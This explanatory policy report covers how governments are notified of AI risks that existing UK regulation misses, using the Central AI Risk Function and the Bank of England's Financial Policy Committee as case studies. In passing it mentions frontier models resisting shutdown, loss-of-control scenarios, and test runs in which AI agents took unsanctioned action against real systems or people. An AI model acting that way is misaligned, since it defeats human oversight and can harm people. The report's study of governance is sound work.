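# How governments are told about AI risks that existing regulation does not cover, and how they respond

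## What an uncovered AI risk is, and the steps from notice to response

An uncovered AI risk is a danger from artificial intelligence that no regulator has the remit, powers or capacity to reduce to an acceptable level. Such risks exist largely because most governments regulate AI through bodies created for other purposes. A financial supervisor deals with AI in banks, a data protection authority with AI that processes personal data, and a communications regulator with AI on social media. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules of jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and finds that four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

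General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and they fit this arrangement badly. A developer fixes a model's capabilities in training, and every product that other companies build on the model inherits them. An official who examines only one of those products will not see everything the model can do. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also carries risks that belong to no particular sector, such as help with making biological weapons or behaviour that resists shutdown. If a regulator finds such a risk but has no means of dealing with it, somebody has to tell the people who can change the law, assign the job or pay for more staff. A notification is a formal notice to government that a risk exists and that nobody is dealing with it adequately.

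Deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) assigns that choice to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. A body that gives notice of a risk has to show why no regulator could keep it to a level that ministers might reasonably set, but doesn't have to choose the level itself.

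### Five kinds of gap

Gaps in regulation differ in what would close them, and so in whom a notification has to reach.

In a remit gap, no regulator is responsible for the risk. The development of frontier models in the UK is an example. The country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when official and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

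Witnesses before the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed about how common gaps in regulators' remits are. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the UK had no regulator for AI in employment, recruitment or large parts of the public sector such as benefits and tax administration (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). At a later hearing with the data protection and equality regulators, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not immediately think of anything that none of the three regulated (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Both accounts can be right. Data protection and equality law apply across the economy, so most harms fall at least partly within some regulator's remit, but neither does much about a model that helps a user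 design a pathogen. Breeze conceded that some AI chatbots and image generators lie at the "fuzzy, grey edge" of Ofcom's regulatory perimeter, the boundary of the firms and activities a regulator may oversee. A July 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, urged the authority to examine AI-mediated services beyond its perimeter, according to *UK watchdogs should assess AI powers gap, financial regulator told in review* (Figueiredo, 2026).

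A powers gap arises when a regulator is responsible for a risk but lacks a power it needs to address it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, compared AI with medicines and asked the three regulators whether any of them could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said the EHRC could not. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said organisations must consult his office about high-risk processing of personal data, but it cannot veto that processing. He nonetheless considers the office's powers sufficient, and it is about to gain more, including the power to compel witnesses. Whether the lack of a veto counts as a gap therefore depends on how much damage a product can do before an investigation can stop it. Similar gaps are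 common outside Britain. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost every body that evaluates AI models lacks the power to act on what it finds.

A coordination gap arises when a risk falls between two regulators' remits. Breeze's example was a chatbot that might be a companion or a therapist. Online safety law seems to suit a companion and health regulation a therapist, but the same product can be advertised as one and used as the other. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem harder. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a March 2026 paper from the forum of UK digital regulators found that agents trigger data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law all at once. Even when four regulators have a claim on a product, a risk can go unaddressed because each has reason to think another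 will deal with it. The final report of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates it.

In a capacity gap, a regulator has the remit and powers to act but lacks the staff or money. Discrimination by AI systems in Britain is an example. Computer Weekly reported that regulators think the Equality Act is largely adequate to address it, but that much of the enforcement is reactive because they lack resources. The EHRC's budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its statutory functions. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut. Ofcom, by comparison, employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. A larger grant would help the EHRC here much more than a new statute would.

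Finally, a law may apply to the company and the technology but miss an event that falls below its threshold. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model, the numbers that make up the trained system. California's law on frontier AI treats the theft of weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the developer can see the theft but usually cannot see what the thief does next. Thresholds also miss harms that are small individually but serious in total. Users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate two or three on a five-point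 severity scale, and the pattern across millions of images four or five.

One risk can involve several of these gaps, and closing one may open another. For example, if a legislature gives a regulator a new remit but no new staff, it replaces a remit gap with a capacity gap. A notification should identify what is missing, because a minister who can tell two regulators to agree on a lead may have no authority to give either of them a new power.

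### Six steps, and how each can fail

Between the first sign of an uncovered risk and a change that reduces it lie six steps. Few real arrangements include all of them.

| Step | Who acts | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developers, testers, regulators, researchers, users | Incident report, test result or complaint |
| Assess | A regulator, an expert panel or a central risk function | Assessment of the risk and of existing powers over it |
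| Notify | The notifying body | Notification to a minister, department or legislature |
| Respond | The addressee | Written response with a decision and reasons |
| Publish | The notifying body or the addressee | Public version of the notification and the response |
| Follow up | The notifying body, an auditor or a legislative committee | Progress report, closure or a fresh notification |

Detection fails most often because the people with the evidence have little reason to share it. Gomez and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI incident, early signs are visible almost entirely to developers, who have the weakest incentive to report them. Developers also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Testing can also reveal risks before they cause harm. The AI Security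 Institute recorded nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

An assessment has to determine how serious the risk is and whether any existing regulator could reduce it. Technical experts can usually judge the severity. The legal question is harder because it requires knowledge of every regulator's powers, and a sector regulator knows mainly its own. This is the argument for a central risk function, a team inside government that tracks risks across all sectors and looks for gaps between regulators. Without such a team, experts can find that a model is dangerous without anyone checking whether existing law covers the danger. The UK government proposed central functions for AI in 2023, but the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* found it unclear whether they would form a unit with enough capability and authority.

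Even a complete assessment may not reach ministers if nobody has a duty to send it. A regulator that notifies ministers of a gap is admitting to the people who set its budget that it cannot control something the public may think it controls. Telling officials informally is easier, but it leaves no document, so nobody has to respond.

Government may respond by changing the rules, providing funding, naming a lead regulator, or accepting the risk. Accepting the risk is legitimate if someone with the authority to do so makes the decision and gives reasons. Failing to reply is worse than a polite reply that decides nothing, but only slightly. The UK government had two months to respond to the human rights committee's report of September 2026 and had made no commitments when the deadline passed, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

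If officials publish none of the exchange, outsiders cannot tell whether the government considered the risk and declined to act or simply neglected it. Publishing too much, however, may give attackers a description of a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Failures of follow-up are harder to notice. A government may hold the consultation it promised, but after the consultation closes and the responsible minister leaves the post, nobody is assigned to check whether the risk has decreased.

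### Why an incident report does not become a notification

Some AI laws already provide for incident reporting, which is easily confused with notification. A company sends an incident report to an authority to describe an event, including what the system did, when, and whom it hurt. In a notification, an authority tells ministers or a legislature that the rules are inadequate.

Reports from companies can help an authority notice a gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell government about much more than accidents, including upcoming training runs, dangerous capabilities and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). One aim is to give policymakers enough information to regulate well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise describes reporting systems as a starting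 point for regulation that need not place further requirements on firms. Someone still has to act on the reports, and this may not happen for several reasons.

An official who reads an incident report typically wants to know what caused the event and whether to investigate. Whether the law could have prevented it is a separate question, and the report form may contain nothing that helps answer it. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus even on what incident reports are for, and they caution that collecting incident data does not by itself reduce risk. A gap in the rules may also be visible only across many reports, so officials who review each one separately can handle every incident correctly and still miss the gap.

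The response also depends on who receives the report. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs the ability to keep sensitive information secure, the competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. A technical agency may have the security and expertise but no authority over the developer. Unless the law requires the agency to refer the problem to a higher authority, it can file the report without taking further action.

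Reporting thresholds are another difficulty, arguably the most serious. Companies must report what existing rules define as reportable, so authorities hear least about the events those rules fail to cover. Many countries have borrowed their reporting channels from older regimes and kept the old triggers. Schwab and colleagues note that even a very harmful AI incident may go unreported if it exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no payment that looks like financial crime. An authority that relied on incident reports alone could wrongly conclude from a lack of reports that AI systems are safe.

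Many countries still lack an established channel for receiving reports of AI risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

### Eight design choices

Schwab and colleagues break an incident reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence, and argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any of these is missing. Of the 27 operative reporting provisions they found, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three state both a period and a consequence. A notification arrangement needs similar elements and some additional ones, because the recipient is a government that must itself act. Eight choices describe any such arrangement.

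The *notifying body* is whoever has the right or the duty to give notice. A body that has only the right can choose not to give notice, out of tact or timidity. Making it a duty removes that discretion but may lead to unnecessary notices.

The *trigger* is the condition that permits or requires a notification. It can be a judgement, such as that existing powers are inadequate, or a defined event. Under the World Health Organization's rules, for example, a state must notify the organization of even a single case of smallpox. Judgement triggers can cover risks that the drafters did not foresee, but they depend on someone being willing to make the judgement.

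The *addressee* should be able to close the gap, and may be a minister, a finance ministry or the legislature. In some arrangements, public bodies report AI incidents only to other public bodies. Schwab and colleagues give Brazil's judiciary and Japan's procurement system as examples. Such reporting creates a record, but it doesn't make anyone accountable to people outside government.

A *deadline* may apply to the notice, the answer or both. Words such as "promptly" are a poor substitute for a stated period, because without one nobody can say when the duty has been breached. The *duty to respond* legally requires government to answer. It usually takes the form of comply or explain, under which the recipient must either act on a recommendation or give reasons for not acting. A minister must therefore take a position but can still reject the recommendation.

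Rules on *publication* set out what the authorities must release and when, and rules on *confidentiality* set out what they may withhold, from whom and for how long. An arrangement needs both, because a notice about a route to a biological weapon should reach ministers in full and the public only in part. Some information can also be shared with a limited group outside government. Kolt and colleagues would let only government see details of how developers build their models, but would let other developers and independent experts see information about risks and safeguards.

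*Follow-up*, the last choice, determines who checks whether the promised action took place, and how often. It also determines what the notifying body can do about a poor answer, such as reopening the matter or taking it past the minister to the legislature.

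## The UK's central AI risk function, 2023 to early 2026

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper setting out how it would regulate AI without an AI-specific law or regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own remits: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (people can challenge a decision and obtain a remedy). Ministers did not put the principles into statute, so regulators had no legal duty to follow them.

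The white paper also proposed a central function inside government to monitor risks across the economy and help regulators coordinate. Many respondents to the public consultation thought the scheme depended on this function, according to the government's formal response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). They warned of overlaps and gaps if each regulator considered AI only in its own domain.

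### What the government promised in February 2024

In that response, the department (DSIT) turned the idea of a central function into a list of commitments, five of which concern risks that existing regulation does not cover.

| Commitment | Due | Latest evidence up to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A team to monitor AI risks across sectors | Already recruited | At work in DSIT since autumn 2023 |
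| A cross-economy AI risk register, with a targeted consultation | 2024 | In use inside government, with no sign of a published version |
| A review of gaps in regulators' powers and remits | No date | The AI minister had seen no overall review |
| A steering committee of officials and regulators | Spring 2024 | Still a proposal in May 2024 |
| Published strategies from named regulators | 30 April 2024 | Thirteen of fourteen listed on 1 May 2024 |

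DSIT intended the register and the review to complement each other. The register would help officials find risks that fell across or between regulators' remits, and areas where existing regulation did not work. The review would establish whether regulators had the powers they needed. Together they would have provided most of the assessment that a notification requires.

The decision whether to put a statutory duty on regulators also depended on this work. Many respondents saw advantages in such a duty. DSIT preferred to keep the arrangement flexible while it was new, and said it would reconsider in light of the regulators' plans and the review of their powers. If the review stalled, the government would lack much of the evidence it had said it needed to decide.

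### CAIRF and the unpublished register

The risk team is called the Central AI Risk Function, or CAIRF. Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament in September 2024 that the department had set it up in autumn 2023 to bring policymakers and AI experts together. Its staff have backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. DSIT also asked them to evaluate whether what government and regulators were doing was reducing risks.

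Saqib Bhatti, a minister in the previous government, said in February 2024 that CAIRF assesses risks, monitors those on the register and identifies who in government owns each one. Looking for an owner is a practical way to find a remit gap, since a risk that nobody will own is probably outside every organisation's remit. But Bhatti did not explain what CAIRF should do when it finds such a risk. Closing a remit or powers gap often takes legislation, and the 2024 response promised only to "prioritise further action", without setting out how a risk on the register could lead to a bill.

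The register gives the likelihood and impact of each risk. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the register covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. So the government tracks at least some of the risks that no sector regulator is responsible for.

Outsiders have seen very little of this. DSIT had said the register would become a "single source of truth" for external groups as well as regulators and departments. Bhatti said a call for evidence on the recorded risks would begin in spring 2024. When asked in Parliament how many risks the register held, the department gave no number but said publication would start that spring, according to an answer republished by Parallel Parliament. The government changed after the general election of July 2024. By December Lord Vallance,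 the science minister, would say only that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, without giving a date.

Some secrecy is defensible, because a register that covers defence and national security may describe weaknesses an attacker could use. For other national risks, the government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a separate National Risk Register, as Narayan explained in a written answer of December 2025. DSIT could have done the same for AI by publishing a version of its register that named each risk, its owner and any gap in regulation, but left out sensitive detail.

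CAIRF can also learn about risks from other departments, but only if they choose to share them. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published that September, is guidance for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. In it, the Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with CAIRF (called the Central AI Risk Toolkit Team in the guidance). The logs are meant to help officials decide which risks need work on their causes and treatments. They cover the government's own projects, so they might show that a model makes unfair decisions about benefits but would rarely show that a commercial model can help someone design a pathogen. The Government Digital Service doesn't ask departments to record whether any regulator covers a risk.

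The scoring method can also rank rare disasters, which are a large part of the worry about frontier AI, below minor problems. Departments rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. A catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a probability below 5% scores 5, while a minor problem with an impact of 2 and a probability of 60% scores 8. Departments may weight the scores, and a sensible official would not rank risks on the product alone.

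### The review of regulators' powers

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee first asked for an analysis of regulatory gaps in August 2023, six months before DSIT promised one. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published in May, the committee's members said that whoever won the coming election must prioritise finishing the analysis and acting on it. They wanted the analysis to include ways for regulators to run joint investigations, refer cases to each other and share information. They also wanted the steering committee to be able to direct regulators where their remits overlapped and guidance was not enough.

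The new government replied in January 2025. The committee had recommended publishing the gap analysis, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary of the exchange. Ministers responded that they had confidence in existing regulators, and pointed to funding and the new Regulatory Innovation Office. The summary mentions no commitment to publish. The government did accept that the most powerful models needed their own legislation, and promised to consult on it "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also said it would put the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, on a statutory footing.

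A year later neither promise had been fulfilled. The UK still had no law on frontier AI safety. At a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing on 25 February 2026, recorded in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he had seen no reason to reform the institute's design but would keep the question under review. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and attended as a guest, asked him whether the gap analysis was complete.

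Narayan replied that the government looked for gaps one harm at a time, and that he had "not seen a single look" at the gaps across AI as a whole. He agreed that he could be confident about current harms within DSIT's areas but not in other sectors. When asked whether every regulator had reviewed its own gaps, he said he could not speak for those outside his department and offered to write to the committee. Officials may have completed parts of the review without publishing them, but a review that the AI minister has not seen is unlikely to have had much influence on policy.

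His alternative worked quickly in one case. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography providers, so an AI chatbot that involves neither other users nor live search can fall outside it. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, told MPs on 3 December 2025 that she had asked officials to check whether the Act covered all chatbots, and that they had found it did not. Her evidence was published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). Onwurah had asked about generative AI the month before. By late February 2026 ministers were seeking a power, through the Crime and Policing Bill, to bring the remaining chatbots within the Act.

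About three months passed between the question in committee and the proposed power. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. There was public alarm about children, one department was responsible for both AI policy and the Act, and a committee chair was pressing for an answer. The government has been slower to respond to live facial recognition. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC, the equality regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the technology was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it.

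A search that starts from harms people have already suffered also misses dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Narayan told the committee he welcomed a shift in international discussion away from long-term risk and towards people's daily experience. That emphasis makes sense for online safety but is poorly suited to a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the first evidence of harm could be an attack.

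### What ministers asked regulators, and what regulators told Parliament

In early 2024 ministers asked fourteen regulators to publish their approach to AI, covering their work on the five principles, the AI risks in the sectors they regulate, their current capability compared with what they needed, and their plans for the next year. The answers could reveal a lack of capacity. Ministers did not ask about risks outside every regulator's remit, or about powers the regulators lacked, which DSIT had reserved for its own missing review.

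The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists thirteen updates, from bodies including the Bank of England, the nuclear regulator and the schools inspectorate. It does not list one from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which ministers had also asked for an update. The same page still describes the steering committee as a proposal. In January 2026, Narayan answered a question about coordination by stressing that regulators were already collaborating extensively.

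Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that in 2024 regulators told the Commons committee they were well placed to respond to AI in their sectors. DSIT had announced £10 million to develop regulators' AI skills and tools, but the committee called this "clearly insufficient", especially compared with the UK revenues of the leading developers.

Three regulators gave a more mixed account to the human rights committee on 4 February 2026. Stephenson said the government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before the 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets, but never did so with the EHRC. She said that with more money the EHRC would examine areas that get less scrutiny, such as social security and criminal justice. She also said the tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after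 leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some may have come home across the Irish land border.

William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office was content with his own powers but accepted that there were "open questions" about foundation models, another term for general-purpose models. Later in the hearing, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom identified a gap. When an MP pressed him on AI-generated misinformation, he said Ofcom has no power over false content that is legal, except where the Act protects children from it, and that he knew of no other UK organisation with that power.

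Breeze added that Parliament had made this choice deliberately when it passed the Act. This differs from the chatbot gap, which officials found only when they checked. Parliament is entitled to leave something unregulated, but it may want to reconsider once AI has made false content much cheaper to produce, and someone has to raise the question again. A public register could prompt this by recording which gaps Parliament chose to leave and when it last considered them.

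MPs obtained these answers by request. A week earlier, ministers had sent regulators a letter with a different request. *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), a template signed by the technology and business secretaries, told regulators to publish a plan by May 2026 for enabling safe AI innovation in their sectors, and to report on it every year. The plans might include guidance on existing rules, approval processes suited to products that change after approval, access to anonymised data, and sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision.

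The ministers recognised that people will adopt AI only if they trust it to be safe. But the annual report was meant to identify changes that would remove barriers to innovation and adoption. The ministers did not ask regulators to name risks they couldn't control or powers they lacked. One more question in the template would have prompted every regulator that received it to report these gaps each year, with almost no extra work.

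### Sectors without a regulator, and missing incident data

The Ada Lovelace Institute had objected to the scheme within months of the white paper. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), it argued that it was unclear who would apply the five principles in sectors with no regulator or only partial regulation.

The government has mostly replied by restating its confidence in existing regulators. In January 2025 it said they were best placed to apply the rules "in most cases". In December 2025 Narayan wrote that data protection, competition and equality law already apply to AI, and that the government would act where existing law was not enough. This is a reasonable answer about discrimination in recruitment, which equality law forbids whether or not recruitment has a regulator. It is weaker where the main safeguard is a public body supervising itself. When Onwurah asked who was responsible for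 ethical standards in the use of AI to assess benefits, Narayan said each department was responsible for its own and that the Government Digital Service set common standards. He could not say what powers the service has to enforce them.

In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, called for a national system for reporting AI incidents because DSIT lacked a central, up-to-date picture of them. According to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*, the centre wanted the system to track real-world harms, coordinate the response to major incidents, investigate root causes and pick up early signs of larger dangers. CAIRF could then use the results in its risk assessments.

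The proposal makes sense because CAIRF had to estimate how likely each risk was, and without incident data it had to rely heavily on expert judgement. It was also the only team in government whose job included looking for gaps in regulation across all sectors, so it would have been a natural recipient of incident reports.

In 2025 the centre turned to the government's preparedness for AI emergencies. Public planning documents partly support its concern. In February 2026 Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI. He said that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review, and that the 2025 edition treats AI as a chronic risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges. He did not commit to adding loss of control. The public register informs emergency planning, but the loss-of-control scenarios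 he mentioned are in DSIT's unpublished register, so emergency services, companies and local authorities that plan from public documents would not find them.

Regulators also could do little to prevent such an emergency before a model's release. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which of them could block a dangerous AI system, Narayan cited only the legal conditions on automated decision-making. He said most other regulators check compliance after release. For finding problems before release and helping developers reduce them, he pointed to voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute.

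### No duty to notify and no duty to answer

By early 2026 Britain had people working on the first two of the six steps, detection and assessment. CAIRF tracked risks across sectors, the AI Security Institute tested models, and regulators knew their own fields. Any of them could pass information to ministers, but outside finance, where the Bank of England has its own powers, nothing in the AI framework required them to do so.

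Ministers asked regulators for strategies in 2024 and for innovation plans in 2026, and the Government Digital Service later encouraged departments to share their logs. These were all requests, so a regulator that discovered a risk existing regulation did not cover could mention it to officials informally, put it in an annual report or keep quiet, and still comply with the framework. CAIRF is part of DSIT, the department it advises, so it could warn a minister there at any time. The warning would be internal advice, however, and the public would not learn of it unless the minister disclosed it.

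Ministers also had no duty to respond to such a warning. They had no deadline, and they did not have to give reasons for doing nothing or publish anything. Select committees came closest to imposing these requirements. By convention the government answers their reports within two months, and the answers are public. Yet the reply to the May 2024 report on AI appeared more than seven months later, on 10 January 2025, according to the committee's record of it, also titled *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The election explains much of the delay, but the delay also shows that the convention gives little protection when Parliament dissolves and a new government has other plans.

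Committees also did most of the follow-up. The 2024 report had recommended that the government tell Parliament every quarter whether its approach was working and whether its own criteria for legislating had been met. These updates would have provided a check that did not depend on any particular MP. Instead, the gap review remained a public issue from August 2023 to February 2026 largely because members of one committee, under two chairs, kept asking what had happened to it.

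## The Bank of England's risk committee and the Treasury

Finance is the main exception to this pattern. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is the part of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, that looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators supervised individual banks, but nobody was responsible for dangers that built up across all of them. Parliament created the FPC after the crisis, and it began work under its statute in April 2013. Like CAIRF, it looks for risks that a single regulator might miss. But it also has a legal power to tell ministers in writing that the law needs to change, and it must normally publish what it tells them.

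### Members and published records

Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, as amended, the FPC has thirteen members: the Governor of the Bank, four deputy governors, the chief executive of the FCA, the Bank official responsible for analysing threats to financial stability, five people appointed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), and a representative of the Treasury. According to the Bank's description of its governance, the Treasury member has no vote.

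One of the deputy governors runs the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers for safety and soundness. The heads of both main financial regulators, who know their own powers, therefore take part when the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) discusses whether anyone can deal with a risk. A Treasury representative also attends, so officials usually hear about a concern before the FPC puts it in writing. This makes it easier to agree on a remedy, but it may also tempt members to settle matters informally, without recording a request.

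The FPC deals with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk to the stability of the UK financial system or a significant part of it. The risk can start anywhere. An AI model developed in California would count if attackers could use it to disable British banks. The same model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would be outside the FPC's remit unless the consequences threatened the financial system.

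Within six weeks of each meeting, the Bank must publish a record of what the FPC decided, including any decision to take no action, with a summary of its reasoning and the text of its recommendations. The record doesn't have to reveal what individual members said. The Bank often publishes much sooner than the law requires. For example, it published the record of the 26 June 2026 meeting eleven days later. The FPC may withhold information if its release would be against the public interest, but it must then consider setting a date for release. If it sets no date, it must keep reviewing whether secrecy is still justified. DSIT has no such duty to review its secrecy about the AI risk register.

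Twice a year the FPC also publishes a Financial Stability Report, which the Treasury must lay before Parliament. Each report assesses the main risks and how well the FPC has met its own objectives. The Governor and the Chancellor must then meet to discuss it, and the Treasury has six weeks to publish a record of the meeting, again with an exception for the public interest.

The Treasury has been less punctual than the Bank. According to *Meeting minutes* (2026), the Chancellor and the Governor met on 26 February 2026 to discuss the December 2025 report. The Treasury published this record on 16 July, twenty weeks after the meeting. Unless it was relying on the public-interest exception, it missed its deadline by fourteen weeks. The record summarises the FPC's concerns, including the high share prices of AI companies, but lists no action that the Chancellor agreed to take.

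### A power to recommend, with no right to a reply

The FPC's strongest power is to give the FCA or the PRA a direction, which they must follow as soon as reasonably practicable. A direction can impose a measure, such as a limit on all banks, only if the Treasury has already listed that type of measure in secondary legislation. The FPC also cannot direct a regulator to do something outside the regulator's powers. Because of these two restrictions, directions cannot address most risks that existing regulation does not cover.

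For those, the FPC can make a recommendation to the Treasury under section 9P of the Act. The section's examples include an order that adds to the list of regulated activities, which would move the regulatory perimeter, and one that lets the PRA demand information from more kinds of company. These are only examples, so the FPC could also ask ministers to put a bill before Parliament.

In the annual letter that sets out the FPC's remit, the Chancellor can say what evidence should accompany such a request. Reeves's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), which the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, sent in November 2025, asks for evidence on three points:

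- There are potential risks that the FPC, the PRA or the FCA needs to address and that they cannot effectively mitigate with current regulatory powers.
- The FPC's proposals would address those risks effectively.
- The changes would not create material unintended consequences, or costs greater than the benefits.

The first of these is close to a legal definition of an uncovered risk, although it covers only a regulator's lack of powers, not a lack of staff. The other two require the FPC not only to warn of a risk but also to propose a remedy and show that it is worth the cost. That is reasonable when a committee of economists wants a new limit on bank lending and has decades of data on loan losses. It would be hard for a body that had discovered a dangerous capability in an AI model and did not yet know what to do about it.

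Rare disasters are also hard to fit into a cost-benefit comparison, since the benefit of preventing one depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. The Act partly allows for this. When the FPC explains a recommendation for one of the orders listed in section 9P, it must estimate the costs and benefits unless it considers that impracticable, but Reeves's third point has no such exception.

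These conditions come from a letter that the Treasury renews every year, not from the Act, so a Chancellor can tighten or drop them without a vote in Parliament.

Even if the FPC satisfies all three, section 9P does not require the Treasury to act, reply or give reasons, and it sets no deadline. Other exchanges under the same part of the *Bank of England Act 1998* have stricter rules.

| Who addresses whom | What the recipient must do | What the public sees |
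|---|---|---|
| FPC directs the FCA or PRA | Comply as soon as reasonably practicable and report on it | The direction |
| FPC makes a comply-or-explain recommendation to the FCA or PRA | Act on it or give written reasons | The recommendation and any refusal |
| Treasury makes recommendations to the FPC | Answer each one in writing | The recommendations and the answers, which also go to Parliament |
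| FPC makes a recommendation to the Treasury | Nothing specified | The recommendation |

For each recommendation the Treasury sends it, the FPC must say what it has done, what it intends to do or why it will not act. Bailey (2025), writing as the FPC's chair, responded to Reeves's letter 23 days after she wrote it. The Treasury does not have to reply when the FPC writes to it.

A comply-or-explain duty would leave the decision with ministers, and the Act already imposes one on two independent regulators. Such a duty would therefore be compatible with the usual constitutional defence of this asymmetry, which is that ministers answer to Parliament for the laws they propose and an unelected committee should not be able to dictate them.

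The Treasury still faces some pressure to respond. A published recommendation is awkward to ignore, the Governor can raise it with the Chancellor twice a year, and MPs can ask about it. The FPC must also regularly review its outstanding recommendations, but the stated purpose is to decide whether to withdraw them, and the Act doesn't require the FPC to judge whether the Treasury has done enough.

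### Mortgage limits, 2014 to 2016

In 2014 house prices were rising fast, and the FPC was worried that households would take on more debt than they could repay. In June it recommended that the regulators limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of a lender's new loans. The regulators agreed, but they could have refused and given reasons. The FPC wanted the power to direct them if it needed to act again.

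That autumn it formally asked the Treasury for powers to order limits on the size of mortgages, relative to the home's value and the borrower's income, for both owner-occupiers and landlords. The Treasury consulted on the proposals for owner-occupiers, and legislation gave the FPC those powers in April 2015, about six months after it had asked. The Treasury consulted separately on the proposals for landlords and did not legislate until late 2016, more than two years after the request.

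Even the slower half of this was quick for a change in regulation, but the circumstances were favourable. George Osborne, the Chancellor, had promised the FPC new powers over mortgages in June 2014, months before it formally requested them. The change needed only secondary legislation of a type mentioned in section 9P. A single department was responsible, and the regulators already supervised the lenders. The episode shows that a formal request can quickly turn an agreement into law, but it is weak evidence of what happens when the Treasury is reluctant or the companies are outside the regulatory perimeter.

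### Cloud providers: five years from warning to oversight

Banks and insurers had moved much of their data and software to computers owned by a few technology companies. Neither the Bank of England nor the FCA could set resilience rules for these cloud suppliers. Regulators could require each bank to manage its own suppliers, but one bank has little influence over a company the size of Amazon and cannot see how many of its competitors depend on the same data centres.

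When HM Treasury (2024) explained how it would decide which suppliers to bring under supervision, it cited the July 2021 record of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The FPC had concluded by then that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, and that further measures were needed. The Treasury acted on this judgement, although the FPC appears to have recorded it without making a formal recommendation under section 9P.

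| Date | Event | Months since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | FPC warns about dependence on cloud providers | 0 |
| June 2022 | Treasury proposes a new regime | 11 |
| June 2023 | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 becomes law | 23 |
| November 2024 | Regulators publish final rules | 40 |
| January 2025 | Rules take effect, with no company yet subject to them | 42 |
| July 2026 | Oversight of the first four companies begins | 60 |
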